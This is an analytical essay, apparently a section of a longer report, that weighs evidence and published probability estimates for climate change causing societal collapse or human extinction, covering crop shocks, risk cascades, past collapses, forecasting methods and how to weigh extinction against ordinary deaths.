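Adaptation can reduce the number of people displaced by sea-level rise a thousandfold. At 5 °C of warming, the IPCC projects about 1 metre of rise by 2100, or 2 metres in the worst case. 80,000 Hours estimates that 1 metre would displace around half a billion people if nobody built defences. It also cites an IPCC figure of 2.5% of the world's people, or about 200 million, for 2 metres, which is hard to reconcile with the half billion. With dikes and similar defences, fewer than half a million people would have to move, even at 2 metres. Tokyo has already adapted to the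 equivalent of 4 metres of sea-level rise, because the city sank during the twentieth century, at about 40 millimetres a year.

However, adaptation takes money and a working government. Halstead writes that if the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the sea could rise by about 5 metres in 100 years. That is only slightly faster than in Tokyo, but it would happen on most of the world's coasts at once, including those of countries that can't afford Tokyo's defences. It still wouldn't threaten the human species. Even if all the polar ice melted, which would take far longer, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty of the world's major cities, but most land would stay dry.

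The failure of farming is harder to dismiss. 80,000 Hours expects that warming of more than 10 °C would destroy agriculture in India and similar climates, because crops cannot grow above certain temperatures. Halstead expects that at 4 °C people would eat more on average than they do today, because improvements in farming will outpace the harm from warming. But the study he uses to illustrate this covers only the years to 2050, long before warming could reach 4 °C.

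*Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018) estimated how 4 °C of warming would affect maize if farmers kept today's varieties and methods. Average production would fall by 46% in the United States, 29% in Argentina, 27% in China and 19% in Brazil. To keep harvests level, American farmers would have to raise yields by about 85% in other ways, and their yields are already close to the most their land can produce. Farmers elsewhere might make up some of the loss by planting in places that are now too cold.

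One expert told 80,000 Hours that drought and failed harvests in a world 13 °C warmer would probably kill hundreds of millions of people. That death toll could approach 10% of the world's population, the threshold for global decimation, and still leave more than 7 billion people alive.

A runaway greenhouse effect, like the one that evaporated the oceans of Venus, would kill everyone. According to Halstead, it would take at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, and burning all recoverable fossil fuel would produce only about 2,000 ppm. In the chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023), who also led the *Climate Endgame* paper, reports the same consensus but thinks newer cloud models leave a little doubt.

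The two disagree more about the geological record. The planet has been 17 °C hotter than now several times without losing all life, and Halstead adds that no burst of warming in the past 145 million years has caused ecological disaster. Kemp cites a 2021 analysis in which about 5.2 °C of warming is enough to cause a mass extinction. He also points out that 6 °C within a century would be about ten times faster than the warming in the worst mass extinction on record. If so, earlier hot periods are a poor guide to the future, whether they seem reassuring or alarming. Humans might also survive a mass extinction of other species, because they can store food and move between continents.

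These arguments imply that extinction through direct effects is very unlikely, but they give much less reason to rule out collapse. 80,000 Hours writes that at 13 °C people would have to live in a much smaller area, "but civilisation would survive". It gives no argument that civilisation would survive. Billions of people would have to cross borders to reach the habitable land, and we can't tell from a map of temperatures whether the states already there would let them in.

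### Indirect routes

Kemp and colleagues worry more about what climate damage might set off. It could trigger another kind of disaster, such as an epidemic or a war between states. It could put many moderate stresses on societies at once, until systems fail together in country after country, as in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. It could also leave people unable to recover from an unrelated catastrophe. In each case climate change is a risk factor, meaning it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without directly causing it.

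To show where warming might lead to conflict, Kemp and colleagues mapped the places likely to have a mean annual temperature above 29 °C by about 2070. They added the capitals of nuclear powers, the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and an index of state fragility. The hottest places overlap considerably with today's fragile states. But the index describes states as they were in 2021, and a country's stability can change greatly in fifty years. Both emissions scenarios behind the map are also above the range that modellers now use.

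Halstead reports that scholars agree climate has so far caused much less civil conflict than poverty and weak government have, but disagree strongly about the future. He thinks the most plausible way for climate change to cause a war between states is by damaging harvests, which leads to civil conflict and then to a clash with another country. He can imagine this happening between India and Pakistan or India and China, although he thinks other causes matter much more there. He finds it difficult to see how climate change could be an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China. This seems reasonable, but few researchers have studied climate and war between states, so there is little evidence for either a low or a high estimate of the risk.

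There is more agreement about recovery. Halstead accepts that a less hospitable climate would make it harder to rebuild after a nuclear war or a pandemic. 80,000 Hours also worries that if warming became very severe, people would probably have already burned the fossil fuels that survivors would need to rebuild, though it doesn't count this as an effect of climate change itself.

Kemp combines all of these routes in an invented story. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 °C. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts to cool the planet with stratospheric particles, which worsens international tensions. A nuclear war follows, and the nuclear winter disables the cooling system. When the smoke clears, the suppressed warming returns within decades. New diseases spread from displaced wildlife, and an altered smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory. The few billion survivors can't restart industry,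 partly because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone. Eventually the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

Heat by itself kills few people in this story. Kemp argues that people might have survived the same climate in a more equal and cooperative world. He calls the story speculative, and it shows how easily a reader can mistake a conceivable link for a likely one. If the story has eight steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 256. Added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. But many other sequences could end the same way, and a proper estimate would have to add up the chances of them all.

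### From failed harvests to unrest

The cascade from bad harvests to unrest is easier to test because parts of it have already happened. In a risk cascade, one harm sets off others across sectors or borders. This one starts when several major food exporters have bad harvests in the same year.

Kemp and colleagues describe the 7% and 86% quoted earlier as the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of output in the four top maize-producing regions, which they say grow 87% of the world's maize. In the original study, by Tigchelaar and colleagues, the percentages are the chance that the four largest maize-exporting countries all lose more than 10% of output in the same year, and the 87% is their share of exports. The chances are similar for the four largest producers, at 6% and 87%. That group includes China instead of Ukraine and grows 68% of the world's maize. The study measures warming from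 the 1980–1999 average, so its warming figures need roughly half a degree added to be comparable with warming since pre-industrial times.

For each country's most productive area, the table gives their estimates of the chance that the yield in any one year is more than 10% below the 1999–2008 average.

| Country | Recent climate | 2 °C warmer | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
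| Brazil | 1.4% | 38.7% | 90.5% |
| Argentina | 3.4% | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| Ukraine | 2.5% | 51.8% | 98.2% |
| All four in the same year | 0.0% | 6.9% | 86.1% |

The last row is the product of the other four, because Tigchelaar and colleagues assume that the weather in one growing region doesn't depend on the weather in another. If bad years tend to coincide, for instance because of El Niño, the 7% is too low, and the true figure could be as high as 39%. The 86% would hardly change, because each country would be almost certain to fall short anyway.

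They would be almost certain to fall short because the baseline stays fixed while average yields drop, by nearly half in the United States. The 86% therefore mostly describes a world in which maize harvests have permanently shrunk. That would be very serious, but it is different from a sudden failure after years of good harvests. If yields decline over decades, farmers can switch crops, plant further north or breed plants that tolerate heat. The study leaves out such adaptation, changes in rainfall and any benefit from extra carbon dioxide. Tigchelaar and colleagues also find that yields would vary more from year to year in most places, which is closer to the kind of shock that could start a cascade. They caution that nobody has tested their statistical model, or any other crop model, at the summer temperatures that 4 °C of warming would bring.

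Newer work partly accounts for the missing rainfall. In *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026) used climate models to simulate soil dryness across the world's maize regions. Under intermediate emissions, they found a 52% chance of at least one drought between 2026 and 2099 that shatters the global record, though individual models ranged from 32% to 80%. Higher emissions raise the chance only to 60%. Regional droughts need to be only moderately extreme to combine into a global record. A 52% chance over 74 years averages about 1% a year, which is far less alarming than 86%, though drought does not always lead to a lost harvest.

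After an ordinary bad harvest, grain stores and trade make up for local losses, according to *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*, a 2024 review of research on Africa. But only a small share of maize is traded. In 2012–2017 the world grew 986 million tonnes a year and exported 125 million. Tigchelaar and colleagues expect that with 2 °C of warming, the four top exporters will grow 53 million tonnes less in an average year, equal to 43% of current global maize exports.

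Governments can then make the shortage worse. During the food crisis of 2006–2008, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine banned maize exports to keep prices down at home, while importing countries made it cheaper to buy from abroad, so supply fell as demand rose. Each ban protects one country's consumers but raises prices for everyone else, which gives other governments a reason to impose their own. Yet these policies account for only about 9 percentage points of the 83% rise in the international maize price, though they contributed more to the rises in rice and wheat prices.

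On average, about two-thirds of the price swings in world maize markets reach domestic markets. Poor households suffer most because they spend much of their income on staple foods. Tigchelaar and colleagues write that where the state offers these households no help with food, urban discontent can make a government vulnerable to collapse. However, the fall of a government does not by itself amount to societal collapse.

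The 2008 food crisis didn't lead to global collapse. For a future food crisis to do so, the shortage would have to outlast grain stores, export bans would have to spread and persist, and unrest would have to destroy the capacity to distribute the remaining food. Kemp and colleagues think any such failure would probably begin in one region and spread. Nobody has reliable estimates of how likely each further step is.

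### Mapping the links

Researchers often draw such chains as causal loop diagrams, in which arrows connect the things that affect each other. A plus sign on an arrow means that a rise in the first thing pushes the second up, and a minus sign means that it pushes the second down. A closed loop of arrows is reinforcing, so that a change amplifies itself, if it has an even number of minus signs, and stabilising if it has an odd number.

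In 2021 Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood used 41 studies to map the links from climate change through food insecurity to societal collapse, which they represented by deaths, conflict and emigration. Kemp calls this perhaps the best study of such cascades so far. The same year, SJ Beard and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing how much climate change adds to global catastrophic risk. It is meant to capture "global systems death spirals", their term for cascades in which, for example, a failing food system and a failing political order make each other worse.

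These diagrams help researchers find loops they might have missed and points where a policy could interrupt a chain. They can't show how likely collapse is. The arrows show the direction of each effect, but unless someone has measured its strength, a link that matters once in a thousand cases looks the same as one that matters every time. Measurements of a link at today's temperatures also can't show what would happen at 4 °C.

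*Climate Endgame* proposes a research programme partly to supply the missing measurements. Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study the extreme states the Earth could enter, the ways warming could cause mass death and the weaknesses that make societies fragile. The results would then be combined into "integrated catastrophe assessments" that include other dangers. One of their more practical ideas is to run standard disaster scenarios through the complex models that economists built to understand the 2007–2008 crash. This might show which places would run short of essentials and which governments would respond with export bans. They also want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. There is a gap in existing research, since a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189, or 9%, discussed extreme health effects or systemic risk in any depth.

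### Derailment

Dyke (2026), in *The worse climate change gets, the harder it becomes to stop it*, warns that worsening damage could weaken societies' efforts to cut emissions, although most people assume it will make them try harder. Dyke and his co-authors call this derailment risk.

Their argument works well as a loop diagram. Damage increases public pressure for climate action, which lowers emissions and so limits further damage. This loop is stabilising because it has one negative link, from action to emissions. But damage also reduces the money available for climate action, which leads to higher emissions and more damage. This second loop is reinforcing because it has two negative links, from damage to money and from action to emissions. The overall effect depends on which loop is stronger.

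Dyke sees early signs of the reinforcing loop in heavily indebted countries. Extreme weather makes it harder for them to repay their loans, so new loans become harder to get. Interest and repayments take up more of the budget, climate spending falls, and the next storm does more harm.

He also gives a political example. In 2024 a year's worth of rain fell in eight hours in the Valencia region of Spain and killed more than 200 people, according to the University of Exeter. The far-right party Vox, which denies climate change, blamed "ideological" environmental policies for leaving people vulnerable, and its popularity then rose. The timing suggests a link, but a party can gain support for many reasons.

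So far, the reinforcing loop doesn't seem to have been the stronger one globally. Climate damage has grown since 2015, while the warming expected in 2100 has fallen from about 3.5 °C to 2.8 °C. However, cheap solar power explains some of that progress, and Dyke is describing much greater damage than any yet seen. If he is right, extreme warming is somewhat more likely than the usual scenarios suggest, since none of them includes a government that gives up on cutting emissions because floods have overwhelmed it.

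Dyke fears that derailment could help push the planet past a threshold into a "Hothouse Earth", where one tipping point sets off another. He concedes that the climate may be more resilient than this. But the threshold could also lie at a lower temperature than scientists first proposed, so he thinks it sensible to minimise the chance of crossing it. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, likewise argue that uncertainty about such thresholds makes precaution essential.

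Dyke also finds it hard to see how a complex industrial civilisation could exist after rapid warming beyond 4 °C. Halstead cites models in which 4 °C lowers world output by only about 5%, and he expects average income to grow by several hundred percent over the century anyway. Other studies, which compare temperature with total economic output, put the loss at around 25%, but he considers them less reliable. Dyke and Halstead disagree partly because the models behind the 5% figure add up separate effects, such as floods, heat and lost harvests, and leave out conflict and tipping points, as Halstead acknowledges. These models therefore can't rule out the kind of collapse that Dyke fears, but Dyke doesn't estimate how likely it is.

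### Evidence from past collapses

Archaeologists can sometimes date a drought precisely enough to compare it with the fall of a state. *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* (Peñuelas and Nogué, 2023) describes how researchers used the growth rings and carbon isotopes of ancient juniper trees in Anatolia to identify a drought lasting several years around the time the Hittite empire collapsed, more than 3,000 years ago. Kemp writes that droughts or small changes in climate seem to have contributed to the fall of dozens of states, including the Assyrian, Khmer and Western Roman empires.

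A list of states that fell during droughts is weak evidence that droughts bring down states, because it omits the states that survived droughts and those that fell in good weather. The Maya city of Caracol, which went through two similar droughts, allows a small comparison. It showed few signs of breakdown during one, while the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. According to Kemp, the main difference was that war and inequality were dividing the city by the time of the crisis. Peñuelas and Nogué likewise find that collapse rarely has a single cause. Among the Maya, they blame political upheaval and the overuse of land as well as climate.

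The word "collapse" can also suggest a more complete ending than the evidence supports. After the fall of Mayapan, a later Maya capital, a network of small Maya states lasted until the Spanish conquest. Some societies adapted well to dry periods. Reservoirs in Sri Lanka have supplied water for farming for 2,000 years.

Unlike ancient societies, modern ones can ship grain across oceans, forecast storms and breed new crops, and many are rich enough to rebuild after a disaster. A drought like the one that struck the Hittites would therefore probably do much less harm to a modern state.

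In other respects people today may be more vulnerable. The climate changes earlier societies faced were small and regional, whereas the coming warming is global and could exceed anything since farming began. Trade protects a country from a local failure but can spread a large one, especially when many countries depend on a few exporters. When an ancient city failed, its people could often move to the countryside and grow food, or join a neighbouring society that drought had not affected. Most city-dwellers today have never farmed. In a global collapse they would have no unaffected society to join, and some of the states involved would have nuclear weapons.

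## Putting a probability on collapse or extinction

No past collapse was global, so nobody can calculate from past cases how often warming ends a worldwide civilisation. Several writers have published probabilities anyway, ranging from about 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 1,000,000. The figures differ partly because they describe different outcomes.

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change covers every kind of existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours and Halstead's summary of *Climate Change & Longtermism* both separate direct from indirect risk. The online forum post *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* gives one figure for climate change and geoengineering together.

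| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | About a century | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Warming severe enough to cause extinction directly | Not stated | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | What climate change adds to other existential risks | Not stated | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction through direct effects | All time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
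| Halstead | Existential catastrophe through indirect effects | Not stated | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
| *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* | Extinction from climate change and geoengineering | This century | 0.0106%, or about 1 in 9,400 |

The fairest comparison is between Ord's figure and Halstead's for indirect effects, since both cover existential catastrophe. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, although the highest value Halstead finds believable equals Ord's estimate.

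These figures don't cover disasters that kill a quarter of humanity but let the survivors rebuild. 80,000 Hours says it has thought less about such disasters. It guesses that even in the worst 1% of scenarios, climate change is extremely unlikely to kill more than a billion people, and that the deaths would probably be spread over roughly a century. It calls the overall risk of a billion deaths "very low" but gives no number.

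This gap could easily mislead the ministry in the earlier example, whose harvest programme was the better choice if the chance of 2 billion deaths was above 1 in 540. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 leaves out every catastrophe from which humanity recovers, so the chance of 2 billion deaths could be much higher. An official who compared Ord's figure with the 1 in 540 threshold might cancel the programme even though it was the better choice.

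### Judgement

For some dangers, researchers can base a probability on a count. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than 1 km wide, which puts the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Researchers have nothing similar to count for climate change, so Ord read the evidence and chose a number that seemed right to him.

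Well-informed judgement can support a rough ordering, for instance that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than asteroids, but not fine comparisons. Ord claims only that his estimates are of the right order of magnitude, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that surprisingly precise. Its author suspects that someone could study these risks for a decade and still not know the order of magnitude. If Ord's figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

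80,000 Hours reaches its direct figure by reviewing the evidence on heat, floods and farming and then guessing how likely the necessary warming is. It argues that unknown dangers should mostly cancel out, because the IPCC saw no need to widen its estimate for "unknown unknowns". A commenter on its profile correctly objected that this passage of the IPCC report concerns only climate sensitivity, and 80,000 Hours itself accepts that sea level and rainfall are much harder to predict. We also can't infer from the IPCC's confidence about sensitivity how governments would behave in a famine.

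The indirect figure is weaker still, because there is no good reason to calculate it from the direct one. The chance of a nuclear war over failed harvests doesn't depend on whether heat alone could kill everyone. Yet 80,000 Hours guesses that the indirect risk is "at most a few orders of magnitude higher" than the direct risk, and so arrives at 1 in 10,000. An earlier version of the profile put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at no more than ten times that, or 1 in 1,000. In the later version, the direct figure is a hundred times lower and the multiplier has grown from 10 to 100.

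### Multiplying along a chain

An analyst who distrusts a single overall guess can split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the estimates. In an invented example, warming has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war between major powers, such a war has a 1 in 10 chance of destroying industrial civilisation, and the survivors have a 1 in 100 chance of never rebuilding it. The product is 1 in 100,000. If each true probability is three times the estimate, the product is 27 times higher, or about 1 in 3,700.

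Halstead built a model that puts numbers on the main considerations for war between major powers. He thinks this is useful because it shows exactly where people disagree, and because people who refuse to quantify still judge what matters most, only less precisely. He also warns that models create false precision and that even a bad model can anchor readers to its number. He found essentially no literature on many of the considerations.

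A chain covers only the routes its author thought of. *The most important climate change uncertainty* makes the same point about economic models that leave out war and mass migration, but adds that the omission is no evidence that the risk of collapse is high. Still, a low figure from a chain should count only as the risk from the listed routes, with an unknown amount to add for the others.

### Combining many forecasts

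Averaging many people's forecasts reduces the influence of any one person's biases. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the most ambitious attempt to do this for existential risks, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were given incentives to explain their reasoning and persuade each other. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

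*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The forecasters' estimates hardly converged over months of argument.

The tournament has no separate figure for climate change, and subtracting the other risks from the total doesn't give a reliable one. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe were 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.1% from artificial intelligence, 1.8% from diseases and 0.05% from natural events such as asteroids. These add up to about 8%, roughly 1 percentage point below the median for catastrophe from any cause. That difference can't be read as the risk from everything else, including climate, because medians from separate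 questions need not add up to the median for the total. And if failed harvests led to a nuclear war, the deaths would already be in the nuclear figure.

In an earlier survey, at an Oxford conference in 2008, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, a figure the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). That survey didn't ask about climate change either. The pollster Spencer Greenberg did ask about extinction from climate change within the next 50 years, and the median answer was 1%. Polls like this measure very small probabilities poorly, because few people will answer 0.00001% unless it is listed as an option.

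Even if a tournament included a climate question, there would be limited reason to trust its forecasts. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reply to Burgess et al* that superforecasters can't accurately predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead. A forecast for 2100 can show what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but nobody can check it in time to learn from it.

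*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), a review of how researchers produce such numbers, finds that researchers often keep citing poorly made estimates when better ones exist. It recommends wider use of the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. None of the climate figures in the table came from a Delphi study. Such a study would at least show whether specialists in food, war and public health agree with the few generalists who have published numbers.

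### Five layers

*Climate Endgame* and its critics differ partly over what it takes for climate change to become catastrophic. In their reply to Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, Kemp and colleagues list five layers in which things could go wrong: human emissions, the Earth's response to them, the impacts of the changed climate, the fragility of societies, and the ways people respond. Suppose each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome. If the layers are independent and failure in any one is enough, the chance of catastrophe is:

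1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, or about 5%

If a catastrophe requires all five layers to fail, the same assumptions give a probability of 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. That is almost 500 million times smaller than the probability if any one layer's failure is enough.

Kemp and colleagues note that the layers are not independent. A country at war, for example, is likely to be both more fragile and worse at responding. Suppose there is a 2% chance that international cooperation breaks down this century. If it does, each layer has a 40% chance of failing; if it doesn't, the chance is about 0.2%. The overall chance for each layer is still 1%, but the layers now tend to fail together.

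| How the failures are related | Any one failure is enough | All five must fail |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 5% | 0 |
| They are independent | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A breakdown in cooperation links them | 2.8% | About 1 in 4,900 |
| They always happen together | 1% | 1% |

Linking the layers lowers the risk when one failure is enough, because several failures in the same century cause only one catastrophe, but raises it enormously when all five must fail. Kemp and colleagues write "Even if each layer were independent (and they are not)", as if dependence could only raise their 5% risk. It would raise that risk if trouble in one layer pushed the chance of failure in the others above 1%, but then the 99% figures would no longer hold.

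A climate catastrophe can require more than one of the five failures, but it does not require all of them. High emissions kill people only if they lead to damaging impacts, and a very sensitive climate could produce extreme warming even from moderate emissions. In one intermediate model, catastrophe requires a failure in emissions or in the Earth's response, then a failure in impacts, then a failure in either fragility or human response. If each failure has an independent 1% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 250,000.

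The 1% is also an assumption. If it were 0.1%, the 5% would become 0.5%. The calculation shows that a chain can be dangerous even when every part of it looks safe, which is a fair objection to studying only the temperature. But the calculation should not be cited as a finding that climate change has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Is the evidence too thin?

In *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad says he doesn't believe existential risk is very high. He teaches at Vanderbilt University and spent three years at an Oxford institute where half his job was to work on longtermism. He praises effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, for demanding evidence about which health and poverty programmes work, but he thinks they moved to something "less supported by evidence" when they turned to existential risk.

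Thorstad made climate change the first case in a series of blog posts on exaggerated risks. He considers it one of the easiest existential risks to study empirically, and he thinks Ord's widely cited figure is much too high. If a prominent estimate is wrong where evidence is plentiful, estimates of less-studied risks deserve even more suspicion. He also thinks unpublished reports and blog posts carry too much weight in these debates, though he acknowledges that he is writing on a blog himself. The sources in the table above are a book for general readers, a careers website, a self-published report and a forum post.

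One answer to Thorstad is that his criticism fits extinction better than existential catastrophe. The research on direct effects makes it very likely that people would survive somewhere, but not that they would always rebuild. Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate covers both extinction and a collapse from which survivors never rebuild. Thorstad is quite concerned about the worst cases and objects mainly to the claim that they include extinction.

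Kemp and colleagues would answer that the evidence is thin because researchers have neglected the question. Thin evidence is a reason for uncertainty, not a reason to believe the risk is small. An estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 needs stronger evidence than an estimate of 1 in 1,000, because even a small chance of a mistake in the reasoning can add more risk than the estimate itself. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is seriously flawed and the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 90,000, eleven times the original figure.

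In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise the field's methods rather than the size of its estimates. They object to simplistic models that treat each threat separately and to the use of expected value under deep uncertainty. They consider both practices hard to justify and below the standard of the best work in disaster research and climate science. If they are right, a better estimate of the risk from climate change alone would not help much, because the danger lies in how warming combines with weak states, weapons and disease.

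Thorstad's criticism is sound against anyone who treats Ord's 1 in 1,000 as a measurement. It also gives some reason to prefer the lower figures for direct extinction, which a large body of physical evidence supports. For indirect risks, there is little evidence for any estimate, and Halstead's 1 in 100,000 is no better supported than Ord's figure.

### Counting climate change as a risk factor

Ord puts the total existential risk over the coming century at about 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Climate change's direct contribution of 0.1 percentage points is 0.6% of that total. But climate change is also a risk factor. If all the other risks together would be 1% smaller without warming, then warming contributes another 0.17 points, more than its direct contribution. If they would be 5% smaller, its total contribution is about 0.93 points, or 5.6% of all existential risk.

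These results depend on which other risks warming makes worse. More than half of Ord's total comes from artificial intelligence, and failed harvests are far less clearly linked to that danger than to war. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. If warming were responsible for 5% of that risk and affected nothing else, it would add 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of warming's direct contribution. The indirect risk is therefore large only if warming worsens several major dangers, or if nuclear war is much more likely to end civilisation permanently than Ord thinks.

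80,000 Hours says in a footnote that a risk factor deserves more attention when it worsens many problems at once, but it doubts that climate change qualifies because it sees few distinct ways for humanity to go extinct. It adds that the other dangers are also risk factors. A pandemic, for example, can raise tensions between states. Halstead expects that larger direct risks will usually have larger indirect effects. So anyone who adds indirect effects to the estimate for climate change should also add them to the estimates for the other risks before comparing them.

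If every risk estimate includes the catastrophes that climate change causes indirectly, the same catastrophe can be counted twice. Suppose that in 100,000 possible centuries, nuclear war ends civilisation in 100 and climate change ends it directly in another 100, for a total of 200. Suppose also that 5 of the nuclear wars would not have happened without warming. An analyst who lists 100 for nuclear war and 105 for climate change counts those 5 wars twice and gets 205.

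Each entry correctly counts the catastrophes that removing that danger would prevent, but adding the entries counts the 5 wars twice, because either stopping the warming or abolishing nuclear weapons would prevent them. To calculate the total risk, an analyst should assign each catastrophe to one cause, usually the last in the chain. To judge a policy, they should estimate how much it would reduce the total, even though the reductions from different policies may add up to more than 100%.

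### Deciding without a number

Steel and colleagues give no probability and argue only that global collapse this century is a "non-negligible" risk. Leaving out a number avoids the anchoring that Halstead warns about and reflects how little anyone knows. But "non-negligible" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, and these might call for very different policies.

Their argument, which treats 4 °C as a rough threshold, is also dated because it relies on two high-emissions scenarios that are now above the range modellers use. Under the Medium scenario, the chance of 4 °C of warming by 2150 is 25%, which is still not negligible. The chance of collapse is lower, unless collapse is certain at 4 °C or also likely at lower temperatures, and nobody has a good estimate of how much lower it is.

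A decision-maker could instead set a limit on the warming itself. Steel and colleagues cite Bettis and colleagues (2017), who define "climate ruin" as warming of 4 °C or more and argue that its probability is higher than the risk of bankruptcy insurers are allowed to run. The comparison depends on the period, because European rules allow insurers roughly a 1 in 200 chance of ruin each year. That adds up to 31% over 75 years, far more than the 3% chance of 4 °C by 2100 under Medium. A civilisation still has reason to set a much lower limit on its risk of ruin than an insurer does, because the customers of a bankrupt insurer can go to another one.

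Kemp and colleagues similarly describe climate policy as insurance against catastrophe. People sensibly insure their houses without knowing the exact chance of a fire. The comparison justifies paying something for protection, but how much to pay still depends on how likely the loss is.

Working backwards from the decision is often the most practical approach. The ministry choosing between clinics and harvests only needs to judge whether the probability of 2 billion deaths is above or below 1 in 540. Experts who refuse to name a figure may still be willing to make that judgement. If the decision is the same at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 100,000, the dispute between Ord and Halstead doesn't affect it. If the decision changes between those figures, the decision-maker should record which figure they used, who supplied it and which outcome it describes, so that others can challenge it.

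## Weighing an unrecoverable outcome against ordinary harms

Two officials can agree on the chance of extinction and still choose different climate policies if they disagree about how much worse extinction is than deaths from heat or hunger. Existential-risk researchers often use importance-weighting, which means weighting an outcome in proportion to everything the world would lose, including future lives. The weight can matter more than the probability. Ord's and Halstead's probability estimates differ by a factor of 100, while the weights in the example below differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

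### Parfit's argument

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. The two wars are almost equally bad if only deaths count. With today's population, the first would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild and their descendants might live for millions of years.

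People can accept Parfit's ranking without adding up happiness. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview, mentions the loss of future science and art, and the trust of earlier generations who worked for people they would never meet. These reasons aren't quantified, so they can't show how many ordinary deaths a government should accept to make extinction slightly less likely.

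Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for 100 years, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. He based his rule of maximising the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe on calculations like this.

The philosopher John Broome applied similar reasoning to climate change in 2010, arguing that a small chance of utter catastrophe could matter more than all the likely harms. He added that nobody can say how much more without deciding how bad it would be if future people never existed. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 2016 that the risk of extinction strengthens the case for deep emissions cuts.

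### Two programmes

Suppose a government can afford only one of two climate programmes. Programme A saves 100,000 lives for certain. Programme B costs the same and lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million. Bostrom's rule favours B, because A does nothing about extinction. Expected value can favour either, depending on whose lives are counted and how long humanity would otherwise last.

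If only the 8 billion people now alive count, B saves an expected 8,000 lives and A is more than twelve times better. If we also count the 10^14 people who would be born if humanity survived, which is 10 billion a century for a million years, B is worth an expected 100 million lives and is a thousand times better than A.

The second figure takes for granted that humanity will survive the whole million years once it has escaped this one danger. Suppose instead that every later century brings a 10% risk of extinction. The expected number of future births is then:

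10 billion × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90 billion

If we also count the 8 billion people now alive, B is worth about 98,000 lives, slightly less than A. The table shows how B's value changes with the later risk, assuming 10 billion births in each century that humanity survives.

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected future births | Value of B, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 billion | 48,000 |
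| 10% | 90 billion | 98,000 |
| 1% | 990 billion | About 1 million |
| 0.1% | About 10 trillion | About 10 million |
| 0.01% | About 100 trillion | About 100 million |

Expecting 10^14 future births therefore amounts to believing that the risk will average about 1 in 10,000 a century.

Permanence matters in a similar way for a collapse that some people survive. Suppose Programme B instead has the same one-in-a-million chance of preventing a collapse that would kill 2 billion people and have a 1% chance of being permanent. Preventing those deaths alone is worth 2,000 expected lives. If a permanent collapse would also eliminate 10^14 future lives, the programme is worth another million. If it would eliminate 90 billion, the programme is worth only another 900, and most of its value comes from the people it would save now.

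### Why a dangerous future is worth less

People who think extinction is likely often also think that preventing it is the most valuable thing anyone can do. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*:

expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

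With 10 billion lives for *v* and 10% for *r*, this gives the 90 billion above, and a higher risk would leave fewer future lives to save.

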